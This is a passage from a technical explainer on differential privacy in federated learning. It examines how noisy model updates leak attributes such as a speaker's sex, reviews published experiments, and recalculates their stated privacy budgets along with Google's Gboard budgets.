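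Faes and colleagues added no differential-privacy noise to the patterns, so their result is not an example of noise failing. It also doesn't show how much the patterns helped the attacker, because they didn't compare their attack with one that used detailed measurements of a donor's gene activity without the released patterns. An attacker would need these measurements to calculate the donor's scores, and they can reveal a lot on their own. For example, activity in genes on the Y chromosome would predict sex with an AUC well above 0.65.

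The selection of donors also explains some of the apparent link between the main released pattern and ancestry, so that part of the link might not hold for the wider population. The pattern separates lupus patients from healthy donors very well, and about 78% of the donors with Asian ancestry had lupus, compared with 51% of the others. Someone who knew only which donors had lupus could therefore have predicted ancestry with an AUC of about 0.64.

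Faes and colleagues say that differential privacy is impractical for studies of this size. Each pattern has 16,500 numbers, and with only 261 donors, any meaningful amount of noise destroyed it. They expect noise to become practical with a thousand donors or more, and they see the ability to infer ancestry as another reason to add it. The noise would limit what the patterns reveal about any one donor's participation. But if many donors share the link between a pattern and ancestry, noise light enough to preserve the pattern would probably preserve the link too.

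### Is statistical inference a privacy violation?

This question became a public debate when the US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. To study the new system's effects, Kenny and colleagues predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. The predictions appeared to be as accurate with the differentially private data as with the published 2010 data. They concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy.

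Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021) that the same result showed the system working as intended. They compare the predictions to telling a 40-year-old smoker that he has a raised risk of cancer. Researchers discovered the link before he was born, so they can't have violated his privacy by discovering it. They write that to claim otherwise is "to define science to be a privacy attack". They add that the census predictions describe a relationship between names, places and ethnicity, not a person, because someone who moves across the country may get a different prediction.

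*A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* takes the same view of the even simpler method of guessing that everyone belongs to the largest racial or ethnic group in their census block. The guess is right about 75% of the time. The paper calls this a "non-attack" because the Census Bureau intends people to be able to infer a block's majority group from the census.

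The best argument on this side is that no privacy rule could forbid these inferences and still allow useful statistics. But under a rule based on participation, the data holder can truthfully promise each person who joins a study that almost everything others might infer about them from its results would have been just as easy to infer if they had stayed out.

Cormode had already argued the other side in 2010, saying that an attacker who can infer someone's private information with high confidence doesn't care whether that person contributed to the data. He cited the statistician Dalenius, who defined a disclosure as a release that makes it possible to determine a person's value more accurately than without it. By that definition, the insurer's inference about Mary is a disclosure.

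Cormode also challenges the assumption that attackers already know the relevant patterns. Few attackers would run a large genetic study, which can take years and cost millions of dollars, but they can use published results for free. Similarly, for the census attacker with 500 records, the released model replaces data that they would have struggled to collect.

He doesn't claim that such inferences break the guarantee, and he concedes that finding these patterns may be the purpose of a study. A patient may want to know that a habit raises the risk of heart disease, even though a healthcare provider could use the same fact to give that patient a lower priority for treatment. He also doesn't treat every successful prediction as equally serious. The attacker never knows for certain which guesses are right. A blackmailer might accept a few false accusations, while the police should need much stronger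 evidence before they search a home. False inferences can also do harm, for instance when an insurer wrongly decides that someone is ill and refuses to cover them.

Dwork agrees that findings can harm people, so the dispute is mostly about whether to call that harm a loss of privacy and who should prevent it. The example of smoking and cancer favours Bun and colleagues because researchers were looking for the link, and knowing about it is valuable to smokers themselves. Many patterns in trained models are by-products. Nobody trained the census model to identify Asian people, and a company that builds a model of emotion in speech doesn't need it to reveal where speakers come from. Preventing such an inference might hinder science very little. The argument that a prediction changes when a person moves house is also weaker for predictions based on a voice or a genome, which people can't easily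 change.

However, Bun and colleagues are right that blaming the noise is a mistake. An engineer who responds to population leakage by lowering ε may make the model much less accurate without removing the pattern, as happened with the Texas model. Jayaraman and Evans agree with Cormode that the source of an inference doesn't matter to the person it harms, but they want researchers to distinguish individual from population leakage because the remedies differ. Ines can avoid individual leakage by keeping her recordings out of the training, but this doesn't prevent population leakage. Protecting her from that depends on the people who control the model, who can restrict access to it or change what it reveals.

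## Who sees the updates, and how many of them

Ines's phone sends a new update in every round it joins, and each one reflects her voice. Someone who can read her updates on the server therefore gets several chances to infer her sex. How well noise protects her depends on how many updates that person sees, and on whether they see hers alone or only summed with other people's.

### Each update is another look

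If her phone adds noise with a multiplier of σ = 10 to one update, the separation for adding or removing her is 0.1. Swapping her recordings for a man's can double that to 0.2, so an attacker who reads this update can guess her sex correctly at most 54% of the time.

Now suppose the attacker reads 100 such updates and adds them up. If her voice pushes every update in the same direction, its effect on the sum is 100 times as large as on one update. The noise is different each time and partly cancels, so its standard deviation grows only tenfold, by the square root of 100. The signal therefore stands out ten times more clearly:

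μ = √T/σ = √100/10 = 1.

The limit on the attacker's success rises from 54% to 84%. To keep μ at 1 over 100 rounds, engineers need σ = 10, whereas σ = 1 is enough for a single round. With σ = 1 in all 100 rounds, μ would be 10, and the guarantee would allow an attacker to identify her sex almost without error.

The total separation grows even when the updates point in different directions. *Convergent Differential Privacy Analysis for General Federated Learning* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof of the general rule. T noisy observations can be treated as one observation with T parts, so by Pythagoras's theorem the total separation is √(μ₁² + … + μ_T²). A round in which her update reveals little adds little to the total, but no round reduces it.

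The rule also covers accidental repeats. If a training program crashes and reruns a round with fresh noise, anyone who sees both results gets an extra look at the same data. The system that Daly and colleagues built for Google's keyboard guards against this. In their example, a program releases the model every ten rounds and fails in round 206. It can restart only from the states saved after rounds 200 to 205, because restarting from an earlier one would release some results a second time.

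### What random participation saves

Most phones skip most rounds, which can hide Ines from an attacker who doesn't know which rounds she joined. Suppose training runs for 10,000 rounds, each using a random 1% of the phones, so her phone joins about 100 rounds. The attacker sees only the sum of each round's updates, with noise of σ = 10.

An attacker who knows which rounds those were can add up just those 100 results, which gives μ = 1 as before. An attacker who doesn't know has to add up all 10,000. That total contains the same 100 updates from Ines, but its noise is ten times as large because it comes from 100 times as many rounds, so μ falls to about 0.1. At this noise level, no cleverer strategy does much better. The limit on guessing her sex drops from 84% back to 54%, even though the noise in each round is the same.

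Sampling reduces the privacy loss only if the choice of phones is random and stays secret, and federated systems often meet neither condition. A server that picks the phones knows which ones took part, and it may be unable to pick them at random. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that a phone can join only while it meets conditions such as charging and having an unmetered network connection, so some phones are available far more often than others. The paper's privacy budgets for Gboard, Google's keyboard, therefore include no reduction for sampling and are based on how many times a phone can take part and how many rounds must pass in between.

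Google's newer system could choose uploads at random, because it collects the encrypted data before training starts. But the operator can still see which uploads the program decrypts in each round, though not what they contain, so Daly and colleagues don't claim the privacy benefit of random selection either. They suggest that the protected hardware could gain this benefit by either shuffling the uploads verifiably or decrypting more of them than it needs and keeping secret which ones it uses.

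### Where the noise is added

Suppose 100 clients take part in a round and the noise on the sum of their updates has to give μ = 1. That noise then needs a standard deviation equal to the clipping length C. If each client adds independent noise with a standard deviation of C/10, the combined noise has a standard deviation of √100 · C/10 = C. But someone who sees one client's update by itself faces only that client's noise, so for that observer μ is 10.

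| Who adds the noise | μ for an observer of the sum | μ for an observer of Ines's update |
|---|---|---|
| The server, after adding up the updates | 1 | No limit |
| Each client, a tenth of C | 1 | 10 |
| Each client, the full C | 0.1 | 1 |

At δ = 0.00001, a separation of 1 corresponds to an ε of 4.4 and a separation of 10 to an ε of about 92. Engineers could therefore report either figure for the same system, depending on which observer they have in mind.

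In the last row, her update is safe to send to a curious server, but the sum has ten times more noise than it needs, which makes the model less accurate. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating synthetic data with differential privacy, says that using local noise to hide everything one user contributes is currently impractical for training across phones. Engineers who want an accurate model therefore tend to calibrate the noise to the sum, and must then ensure that nobody sees anything but the sum.

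### What secure aggregation has to guarantee

Secure aggregation can provide this, since the server learns only the total. In *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition*, Zhang, Ezzeldin and colleagues (2024) asked whether the other clients' updates could also replace the noise. In their four-user example, only one user's update has nonzero values in the last quarter of its entries, so that part of the sum reveals those values exactly. They conclude that the conditions for a sum to be differentially private without added noise almost never hold in practice, especially for large neural networks.

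So the clients still need to add noise, and a reported μ of 1 for the sum holds only if several other conditions are met. Ines's phone has to clip her update before encrypting it, because the server can't read the encrypted update to check its length. The encryption also works on whole numbers, so the update has to be rounded, which can make it slightly longer. Xu and colleagues allow for this by calculating the budget with a slightly larger clipping length.

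The server must not obtain overlapping sums either. If it had one total that included Ines's update and another total of the same updates without hers, it could subtract one from the other and get her update with only her own share of the noise.

Enough honest clients have to add their shares of the noise and keep them secret. If 50 of the 100 clients collude with the server, they can subtract their own updates and noise from the sum, which leaves half of the noise variance and raises μ from 1 to 1.4. According to Capano and colleagues, if up to t of n clients may collude and s may drop out, each client has to add at least 1/(n − t − s) of the variance that the sum requires, instead of 1/n.

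Tolerating 99 colluding clients out of 100 this way requires each client to add all the noise the sum needs. If none of them colludes, the total noise has 100 times the necessary variance. In tests on small images, Capano and colleagues found that preparing for this much collusion cut accuracy by up to 70 percentage points. Several servers can instead jointly generate one set of noise under encryption, so that none of them knows it, but this made federated training more than ten times slower in the same tests. Capano and colleagues also found that most of the surveyed methods that add noise during federated training don't account for collusion.

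A dishonest server can weaken secure aggregation, which hides Ines's update among those of the other clients. If the server controls most of those clients, it knows their updates and noise and can subtract them from the sum. Her update is then protected only by her own small share of noise and whatever the remaining clients contribute. The server could also send her phone an altered model that makes her update more revealing, or leave out the noise if adding it is the server's job.

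The clipping and noise on Ines's own phone still protect her in all these cases. The limit they provide holds for any model the server sends, though an altered model can bring actual attacks closer to that limit.

Trusted hardware is meant to remove the need to rely on the server operator's honesty. In Daly and colleagues' system, before a phone uploads data, it checks that a public log lists the programs allowed to process that data. Outside experts can inspect those programs to see whether they add the promised noise. Users must then trust the hardware instead of the operator, and current hardware of this kind has known weaknesses.

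### Inferring sex from noisy speech updates

The speech experiments show how much the number of visible updates can matter. In a 2022 study, Feng and colleagues added noise on each client and let the attacker see anywhere from one of a client's updates to all of them.

The experiments used three collections of emotional speech, recorded by 10, 91 and 12 people. In each test, one collection supplied the private data and the attacker used the other two to simulate the training. With two ways of turning sound into numbers, this gave six conditions. The classifier that inferred sex used only changes to the first layer of the emotion model, because Feng and colleagues had found in 2021 that most of the leakage came from that layer. To use several updates, the attacker combined them before classifying.

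The table gives averages over these six conditions for an attacker who sees one update. Recall for sex averages the shares of women and men whom the attacker labels correctly, so guessing gives 50%. Recall for emotion is the same kind of average over the emotions.

| Stated ε | Recall for sex, one update | Range | Recall for emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 86% | 78–93% | 59% |
| 50 | 61% | 52–69% | 58% |
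| 25 | 54% | 51–59% | 58% |
| 10 | 51% | 50–52% | 57% |
| 5 | 50% | 49–50% | 54% |

When the attacker saw only one update, even the weakest noise sharply reduced its success, and it lowered the emotion model's score by less than one percentage point on average. But with all of a client's updates, the attacker's recall reached about 82% at ε = 50 and also rose clearly at ε = 25. At ε = 10 and ε = 5, seeing more updates helped the attacker little. The strongest noise, at ε = 5, lowered the emotion model's score by between 3 and 9 points, depending on the condition.

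These results roughly fit the square-root rule. Each client joined about 20 of the 200 rounds, so seeing every update should raise the signal-to-noise ratio about 4.5 times. If one update gives a recall of 60%, 20 equally informative ones would give about 87%, but if one gives 51%, 20 would give only about 54%. So the small improvement at ε = 10 doesn't mean that combining updates stops helping when the noise is strong. An attacker who watched a longer training run would gain more.

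The percentages are best treated as rough. Two of the datasets had only 10 and 12 speakers, and Feng and colleagues split each speaker's recordings among ten simulated clients, so many clients held recordings of the same person. They also trained the attacker's classifier on updates without noise, which makes it a weak test of the defence.

### What ε = 50 means in these experiments

The stated budgets are harder to interpret than the attack results. The experiment set the standard deviation of the noise with the formula

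S · √(2qT · ln(1/δ))/ε,

where S is the most that one recording is supposed to change the update, q = 0.1 is the share of clients in each round, and T = 200 is the number of rounds. The product qT is the 20 rounds in which a typical client takes part.

The δ of 0.5, which lets the guarantee fail half the time, also reduces the noise. At δ = 0.00001, the formula gives about four times as much noise, because √ln(1/δ) is 3.4 instead of 0.83.

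The formula also omits a term that is negligible only for small budgets. A standard conversion for Gaussian noise is

ε = μ²/2 + μ · √(2 ln(1/δ)),

and the formula in the speech study corresponds to the second term alone. At a stated ε of 50, an observer of all 20 updates has a separation of about 42 for the replacement of one recording. The missing term, μ²/2, is then about 900. An exact calculation gives an ε of about 900 at δ = 0.5 and about 1,080 at δ = 0.00001. One update alone does satisfy the stated budget of ε = 50 and δ = 0.5, but the 20 updates together don't. Even the noise for a stated ε of 5 corresponds to about 26 at δ = 0.00001.

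Despite the study's title, the privacy unit is one recording. S is the largest change to a whole clipped update, divided by the number of recordings the client holds, which was roughly 25 to 40 in these experiments. Changing the speaker's sex changes all of those recordings, so noise meant to hide it would have to be 25 to 40 times as strong for the same separation. The division may not be valid even for one recording, because the algorithm as printed clips the client's combined gradient instead of each recording's contribution.

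A client-level guarantee of ε = 50 at δ = 0.00001 requires a separation of about 6.7, which would have taken roughly 150 to 250 times as much noise as the experiment added at its stated ε of 50. That much noise from each client would probably have ruined the emotion model.

The label "ε = 50" in this study therefore identifies only a noise level. It doesn't limit how well an attacker can infer a client's sex, and the 82% recall doesn't show that an attack broke a client-level guarantee of 50. The attack's failure at ε = 10 doesn't show that the noise guaranteed protection there either, since the separation for a single recording was still about 8.5. The experiment does show that noise that nearly defeats this attack on one update can fail when the same attacker sees 20 updates.

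### Does leakage level off during training?

If separation keeps growing with √T, any fixed amount of noise eventually stops protecting anyone. Sun and colleagues dispute this conclusion for federated learning. They analyse federated averaging with noise that each client adds before sending, and prove that under certain conditions the separation for the final model has a ceiling. If the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, shrinks in a suitable way from round to round, the separation after T rounds is at most

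(the bound for one round) · √(2 − 1/T).

After 100 rounds, this factor is 1.41, compared with 10 under the ordinary rule for adding up rounds. With a constant learning rate there is still a ceiling, but it rises with the number of steps each client takes between rounds.

The final model shows the influence of early rounds only indirectly, because each round starts from a noisy model and adds more noise. If Ines's recordings shifted the model in round 5, the noise from rounds 6 to 100 partly covers that shift. To limit how fast later training could magnify the shift, the proof assumes that the loss is smooth, meaning that a small change to the parameters causes only a proportionally small change in the gradient. Many neural networks don't strictly satisfy this assumption, because they use functions with sharp corners.

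The ceiling applies to someone who sees only the final model. Sun and colleagues analyse the privacy of the shared model, but not of what clients upload. A server that reads all of Ines's updates gets each noisy observation separately, and later noise doesn't hide the earlier ones. Later noise also doesn't hide the earlier shared models from another client that keeps them, although that client sees only averages. Like the speech study's guarantee, the proof covers replacing one sample, so changing all of a client's recordings could produce a much larger separation.

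The proof and the square-root rule are therefore compatible. The forum-post audit described earlier found a similar gap between the two kinds of observer.

Sun and colleagues also ran attacks to see whether leakage levels off in practice. In their attribute-inference test, the attacker had to tell whether a small photograph showed an animal. The table gives the attacker's accuracy on 1,000 samples. Here σ is the standard deviation of each client's noise, not a multiple of the clipping length.

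| Noise | 100 rounds | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 | 30% | 52% | 59% | 67% | 74% |
| σ = 0.01 | 30% | 46% | 53% | 59% | 62% |
| σ = 0.1 | 20% | 28% | 34% | 39% | 43% |

Sun and colleagues interpret these results as convergence. The gains get smaller with noise, but accuracy was still rising by 3 to 4 points per 100 rounds when the test ended, so the figures don't show where accuracy would level off.

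The accuracy figures are also strange for a question with two answers. Six of the ten classes in this dataset are animals, so always answering "animal" would be right about 60% of the time on a balanced sample. An attacker who is right only 20% of the time could reverse every answer and be right 80% of the time. Either the percentages measure something other than ordinary accuracy, or the attack worked badly. Also, a model that gets better at recognising pictures will get better at separating animals from vehicles, whether or not it reveals anything about its training data.

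In a separate test, an attacker tried to identify 10 target clients among 100 from intercepted parameters. Without noise, the attacker eventually found all ten. With σ = 0.1, the success rate stayed between 20% and 40% from round 200 to round 1,000, while with σ = 0.01 it rose from 40% to 70%. Each client accounts for 10 percentage points. The square-root rule matters for an attacker who combines evidence from all the rounds, but Sun and colleagues don't describe one.

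The analysis suggests a way to reduce leakage from the final model. If training penalises a client for moving far from the shared model, differences in one client's data have less effect. A moderate penalty reduced the measured distance between models trained on neighbouring datasets from 31 to 19 with no loss of accuracy. A stronger penalty reduced the distance to 6 but lowered accuracy by 4 points.

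### Budgets of deployed systems

Google has published privacy budgets for the keyboard models it trains on people's phones. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), the first with a formal privacy guarantee was a Spanish next-word prediction model, which Google deployed in February 2022. Google now requires differential privacy for all new federated training of keyboard language models.

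Google states these budgets as ρ, the parameter of zero-concentrated differential privacy. For Gaussian noise, ρ = μ²/2, so the ρ values of successive rounds with independent noise add. The table converts each ρ into ε, using Xu and colleagues' δ of 10⁻¹⁰. It also gives the highest success rate the guarantee permits for guessing an evenly split attribute such as sex.

| Keyboard models | ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | Limit on guessing |
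|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish next-word model, 2022 | 0.81 | 8.5 | 90% |
| 13 next-word models, 2023 | 0.25–1.86 | 4.5–13.7 | 76–97% |
| 7 models that re-rank suggestions, 2023 | 0.32–0.99 | 5.1–9.6 | 79–92% |
| English production model before the new system | 0.641 | 7.5 | 87% |
| English model from the new system, 2026 | 0.215 | 4.1 | 74% |

The privacy unit in the 2022 and 2023 models is everything one device contributes, so someone who types on both a phone and a tablet has less protection than the table shows. The budget uses the zero-out definition, so the limits in the last column are adjusted to cover a swap between two real contributions.

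The 2023 models all used a noise multiplier of 7 and at least 6,500 phones per round. Their privacy budgets (ρ) differ largely because of how often a phone could take part. The next-word model for Portuguese in Portugal had about 830,000 phones available, and each could take part up to eight times in 530 rounds, which gave a ρ of 1.86. One of the American English models had about 15 million phones available and used each at most twice in 1,360 rounds, which gave a ρ of 0.25.

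Engineers can lower the count by making phones wait longer between contributions. For the Spanish model, Xu and colleagues increased the minimum wait from one day to six. The new version had a ρ of 0.35 instead of 0.81 and made slightly better predictions.

The new system schedules contributions more evenly, because all the data are available before training begins. Over 5,000 rounds of training an English model, the old system could use one phone's data up to eight times, and the new one at most three times. The new schedule reached a ρ of 0.232 with a noise multiplier of 5.16, while the old one would have needed 9.54.

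The simple formula √T/σ doesn't reproduce this budget. For three contributions and a multiplier of 5.16, it gives a separation of 0.34, while a ρ of 0.232 corresponds to 0.68. The two values differ because Google doesn't draw independent noise for each round. As Pillutla and colleagues explain, correlated noise cancels part of the noise added in earlier rounds, so less noise builds up in the model. The cancellation also helps an observer who compares rounds, and the budget has to account for that.

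These budgets don't protect Ines equally from everyone. In 2023, the server added the noise after combining the updates. Xu and colleagues used secure aggregation for two of the next-word models, but the server still saw the exact sum of the updates before adding noise. For the other models, the published ρ limits what someone can learn from the released model, but not what a curious operator could have read in a phone's update. In the new system, the budget also covers the operator, as long as the hardware keeps its contents secret.

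## How much noise stops the attacks, and what it costs

Suppose Ines's phone trains a model with 50,000 parameters and adds noise with a multiplier of σ = 0.1 to her update. Each parameter gets its own random number, so the noise spreads over 50,000 directions. By Pythagoras's theorem, its total length is √50,000, or about 224, times its typical size in any one direction. With σ = 0.1, the noise is therefore about 22 times as long as the longest update that clipping allows. An attacker could still infer Ines's sex from the noisy update, even though it would look like pure noise to someone reading the numbers.

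### Noise in every direction, a signal in a few

Let a woman's update and an otherwise identical man's update lie a distance D apart. As with the basic guarantee, an attacker who knows the line between them faces only the noise along it, so the separation is

μ = D/(σC).

If D equals the clipping length C, the separation is 10, and the attacker is wrong about once in 3.5 million guesses. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula. A correctly calculated privacy budget already accounts for an attacker who knows the direction, so a bigger model doesn't make the same noise multiplier safer.

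A less careful attacker might calculate the man's update and measure how far the noisy update lies from it in all directions together. With d parameters, the separation is then only about

D²/(σ²C²√(2d)).

For the same update, that is 0.32, and the attacker is right 56% of the time. Between these extremes, an attacker might know only that the difference lies within a particular set of 50 directions. By measuring the distance within those 50, the attacker would be right more than 99% of the time.

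Attackers first have to find these directions. They can simulate updates from other people's data and use principal component analysis to find the directions in which the updates vary most. How well this works depends on how many examples they have and how noisy the examples are. So a failed attack may mean that the noise hid the attribute, or only that the attacker looked in the wrong directions.

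### What gradients reveal without noise

Li and colleagues tested attacks on gradients, which are the parameter changes that a single training step calls for. They set up the attack as a game:

1. Draw a value of the sensitive attribute, such as "woman", and a batch of records that all share it. The batch usually has 16 records.
2. Calculate the gradient for the batch and apply a defence, if there is one.
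3. Give the attacker the result and the current model.
4. Train the model for one pass through the whole training set of 5,000 records, which the batch also came from, then calculate a new gradient for the same batch. Repeat this for several rounds.
5. Ask the attacker for the attribute.

The attacker has 1,000 other records with known attributes. They draw many batches from these, calculate the gradients, and train a classifier to recognise the attribute. An attacker who sees several rounds trains a new classifier for each and adds up the evidence:

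log P(a | all rounds) = Σ log P(a | round i) − (R − 1) · log P(a) + constant,

where a is a possible value and R is the number of rounds. The subtraction keeps the attacker from counting their prior knowledge R times.

The table gives results for attackers who saw several rounds, when the attribute was not a field in the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Data | What the model predicts | What the attacker infers | AUC |
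|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 US census | Income above $50,000 | Sex | 0.99 |
| Medical records | Whether a mortality index is above zero | Sex | 0.83 |
| Emotional speech, 91 actors | Emotion | Sex | 0.90 |
| Celebrity photographs | Smiling | High cheekbones | 0.999 |
| Photographs of faces | Age group | Ethnicity | 0.92 |

In the speech data, the correlation between sex and emotion was only −0.01, so the attack didn't depend on women and men expressing different emotions. On the census and medical data, attackers did about as well when sex was removed from the model's input as when it was included.

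Larger batches leaked more, because averaging over many records cancels much of their individual variation but preserves what they share, such as the voice in Ines's recordings. This doesn't apply in the same way to a hospital whose batches mix women and men, though a larger batch could also help an attacker estimate more accurately what proportion of the records have an attribute.

Attacks on a single round became weaker as training progressed, because the gradients shrink as the model fits its data better. Seeing more rounds usually helped the attacker, but an attacker with only 100 records to learn from did no better with ten rounds than with five, probably because the errors in the ten classifiers also added up.

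### Defences against an attacker who knows them

Li and colleagues tested five defences on the census data, each against an attacker who didn't know about the defence and one who did. The informed attacker applied the same defence to the simulated gradients before training the classifier.

Two of the defences shrink the message. One deletes the smallest 99% of the gradient's entries, and the other keeps only each entry's sign. A third makes small changes to the gradient to mislead a classifier. All three reduced the uninformed attacker's advantage to zero, but none worked against the informed attacker.

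Li and colleagues measure an attacker's advantage on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the more common sex and 1 is always guessing correctly. Without a defence the advantage was 0.94, and deleting 99% of the entries lowered it only to 0.78 for the informed attacker. The misleading changes raised it to 1.00, because the method calculated them from the person's sex, which left a pattern that revealed it. The fourth defence, which limits how much information passes through the model's inner layers, didn't stop either attacker.

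Only clipping and Gaussian noise brought the informed attacker's advantage close to zero. The clipping length was 2 and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. Li and colleagues state an ε of 96.9 per training step for these settings, with δ = 0.00001.

A second attacker compressed the gradients differently. The first had divided the entries into small groups and kept the largest entry in each, while the second used principal component analysis to keep the 50 directions with the most variation.

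| Stated ε per step | How the attacker compresses gradients | AUC | Correct guesses | Women or men detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96.9 | Largest entry in each group | 0.30 | 57% | 0.2% |
| 96.9 | 50 main directions | 0.98 | 94% | 73% |
| 6.46 | 50 main directions | 0.70 | 70% | 5% |

The noise that had seemed to work barely hindered the second attacker. Reducing the share of correct guesses to 70%, close to the 68% achieved by always guessing the more common sex, took 15 times as much noise. But the AUC was 0.70, so the updates still contained information about sex, which an attacker could use by guessing only in the clearest cases.

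The first attacker's AUC of 0.30 is also odd because it is well below the 0.50 expected from random guessing. Reversing that attacker's ranking would raise the AUC to 0.70, as high as the second attacker's AUC against 15 times as much noise. So even the first result isn't good evidence that the noise hid the attribute.

The stated budget of 96.9 is also too low, because it comes from a textbook formula that is valid only for ε below 1. With a clipping length of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the separation for one record is 20 standard deviations, which gives an ε of about 284. Even that figure covers only one record, while the attacker was looking for an attribute that all 16 records shared.

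Li and colleagues explain the results with information theory. A defence succeeds if it reduces the information that the released gradient contains about the attribute. Noise does this by limiting how much of the original gradient anyone can recover, but shrinking a message doesn't necessarily do it. For a single clipped contribution, the limit is at most 1/(2σ²) nats, or 0.72 bits at σ = 1, however many parameters the model has. At σ = 0.05, the multiplier in the experiment, the limit is about 289 bits, while a person's sex takes up at most one bit.

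They conclude that noise strong enough to fully prevent inference often makes a model much less useful. However, their comparison of privacy with accuracy only includes noise up to a standard deviation of 0.1, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the model would lose with the 15-fold increase.

### An audit that supports a large ε

Despite these results, Li and colleagues argue that engineers can accept large privacy budgets when they want to prevent attribute inference. They base this on an audit of single training steps. The auditor chooses a census record and tosses a coin to decide whether to change one of its attributes. The auditor then sees the record's noisy gradient, knows everything else about the record, and must decide whether the attribute changed. To make the test harder for the defence, the auditor invents a record whose gradient changes as much as possible with the attribute.

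The stated ε was 16 to 26 times as large as the ε measured this way. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to clipping, which limits the effect of a whole record. Each record had 14 attributes, and changing one of them should usually move the gradient less than changing all of them.

This explanation is plausible, but the size of the gap is doubtful because the auditor used a weak test. The auditor knows what the gradient would be without the change, but measures only the noisy gradient's distance from it, counting all directions equally. This discards most of the evidence, as in the example of Ines's update. The audited network had one layer of 100 neurons, so it must have had at least about 1,600 parameters. If the attribute moved the gradient by a distance of 1, the auditor's separation would be less than 2. An auditor who calculated both possible gradients and measured along the line between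 them would get a separation of 10.

The number of trials may also have limited the result. The stated budgets and ratios imply measured ε values between about 4 and 7.4. The audit's first test used 5,000 trials. With that many, the measured ε can't be much higher than 7.8 if there is at least one error of each kind.

The audit also covers only one record in one step. In the same study, an attacker who saw a batch of 16 records with a shared attribute was right 94% of the time at a stated ε of 96.9. This is a strong reason not to rely on a budget that large for a client like Ines's phone.

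### Property inference with up to 30 participants

An earlier experiment measured the downside of adding noise. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2022), Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro trained a model to recognise the sex of people in photographs. Between 5 and 30 participants each held an equal share of the data and trained for 300 rounds. One of them, the attacker, tried to infer from the training whether another participant's photographs showed people of a certain race.

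Naseri and colleagues compared noise that each participant added during training to protect individual photographs with noise that the server added to protect all of a participant's data. They looked for privacy budgets at which the model still worked, then ran the attack.

| Participants | Attack AUC: no noise | Local noise, ε = 10.7 | Central noise, ε = 8.1 | Model accuracy: no noise | Local noise | Central noise |
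|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 90% | 83% | 85% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 89% | 81% | 83% |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 87% | 78% | 79% |
| 30 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 81% | 68% | 73% |

The noise lowered the model's accuracy by 5 to 15 percentage points and hardly affected the attack. Increasing the number of participants did stop it, because each participant's photographs then had less influence on the combined model. This would not have stopped an attack by a server that reads individual updates.

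With a smaller central privacy budget of ε = 4.7, the model was only 51% to 59% accurate, little better than a coin toss. So Naseri and colleagues found no setting in which central noise both prevented the inference and left the model useful.

In the same study, noise worked better against membership inference. On small photographs of 100 kinds of object, an attack by another participant was right 75% of the time without noise, 55% with local noise at ε = 8.6, and 52% with central noise at ε = 5.8. The noise reduced the model's accuracy from 82% to between 68% and 69%. The two experiments used different data, but the contrast makes sense for local noise, because membership inference relies on the trace of one record, while the other attack relies on a pattern that many of a participant's photographs share.

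Central noise should protect each participant's whole contribution, but it lowers accuracy more in a small federation. If the server adds noise of σC to the sum of updates and then averages, each parameter gets noise of σC/n, where n is the number of participants. Ten participants therefore get 650 times as much noise per parameter as the 6,500 phones that Google requires in each round. Accuracy also depends on how clients train. In de Carvalho Bertoli's genomics simulations at ε = 200, accuracy was lower when clients made 20 passes through their data per round than when they made one or five. He suspects that clipping distorts training more when clients make more passes.

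### Recognising the sender from motion data

A more recent experiment seems to show that noise can protect privacy with almost no loss of accuracy. In *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning*, Akarma, Syed and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which client had sent an update. This attack uses the same kind of evidence as attribute inference, though it has a different goal. As a substitute for data from cars, they used recordings from motion sensors worn by 30 people. The model had to recognise six activities, such as walking.

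They split the data among ten clients and gave each client a different mix of activities. The server trained several classifiers on the updates from the first 8 of 20 rounds, labelled with the senders' names, and then tried to identify the senders of later updates. Since the data was split by activity, not by person, the attack probably identified clients by their mix of activities more than by how any one person moved.

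Without a defence, the attack was right almost every time. Akarma and colleagues then clipped the updates and had each client add noise.

| Defence | Model accuracy | Attack accuracy | Printed ε | Recomputed ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | about 100% | none | none |
| Clipping only | 94% | 13% | none | none |
| Clipping, σ = 0.05 | 94% | 16% | over 1,000 | 4,429 |
| Clipping, σ = 0.1 | 93% | 15% | 296 | 1,215 |
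| Clipping, σ = 0.2 | 90% | 16% | 74 | 357 |
| Clipping, σ = 0.5 | 67% | 16% | 12.1 | 83 |
| Clipping, σ = 1 | 38% | 15% | 31.4 | 31 |

Akarma and colleagues recommend a σ between 0.1 and 0.2, where the attack does little better than guessing, which would be right 10% of the time, and the model's performance drops by only a few points. But the attack was already this weak without noise, and adding more noise did not weaken it further. The experiment therefore shows how much performance the model loses, but provides no evidence that the noise protected anyone.

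The effect of clipping is also hard to explain. Akarma and colleagues say that clipping hides differences in the length of the updates, but their attacker rescales every update to the same length before classifying it. Clipping changes only the length, so the classifier should receive the same input with or without it. Clipping does change the course of training, which may have made later updates harder to recognise. The drop could also come from a difference in how they ran the two tests or from a mistake in the code.

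The printed budgets contain an obvious error, because ε rises from 12.1 to 31.4 when the noise doubles. For T rounds, the paper's own formula is

ε = the smallest value of Tα/(2σ²) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1) for any α above 1.

With a = T/(2σ²), the minimum is at α = 1 + √(ln(1/δ)/a), which gives

ε = a + 2√(a · ln(1/δ)).

For 20 rounds and δ = 0.00001, this gives the figures in the last column. The printed values for σ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 are far too low. In the recommended range, ε is between 357 and 1,215, so the guarantee rules out practically nothing. Telling two clients apart involves a substitution, which would raise ε further, for example from 31 to 83 at σ = 1.

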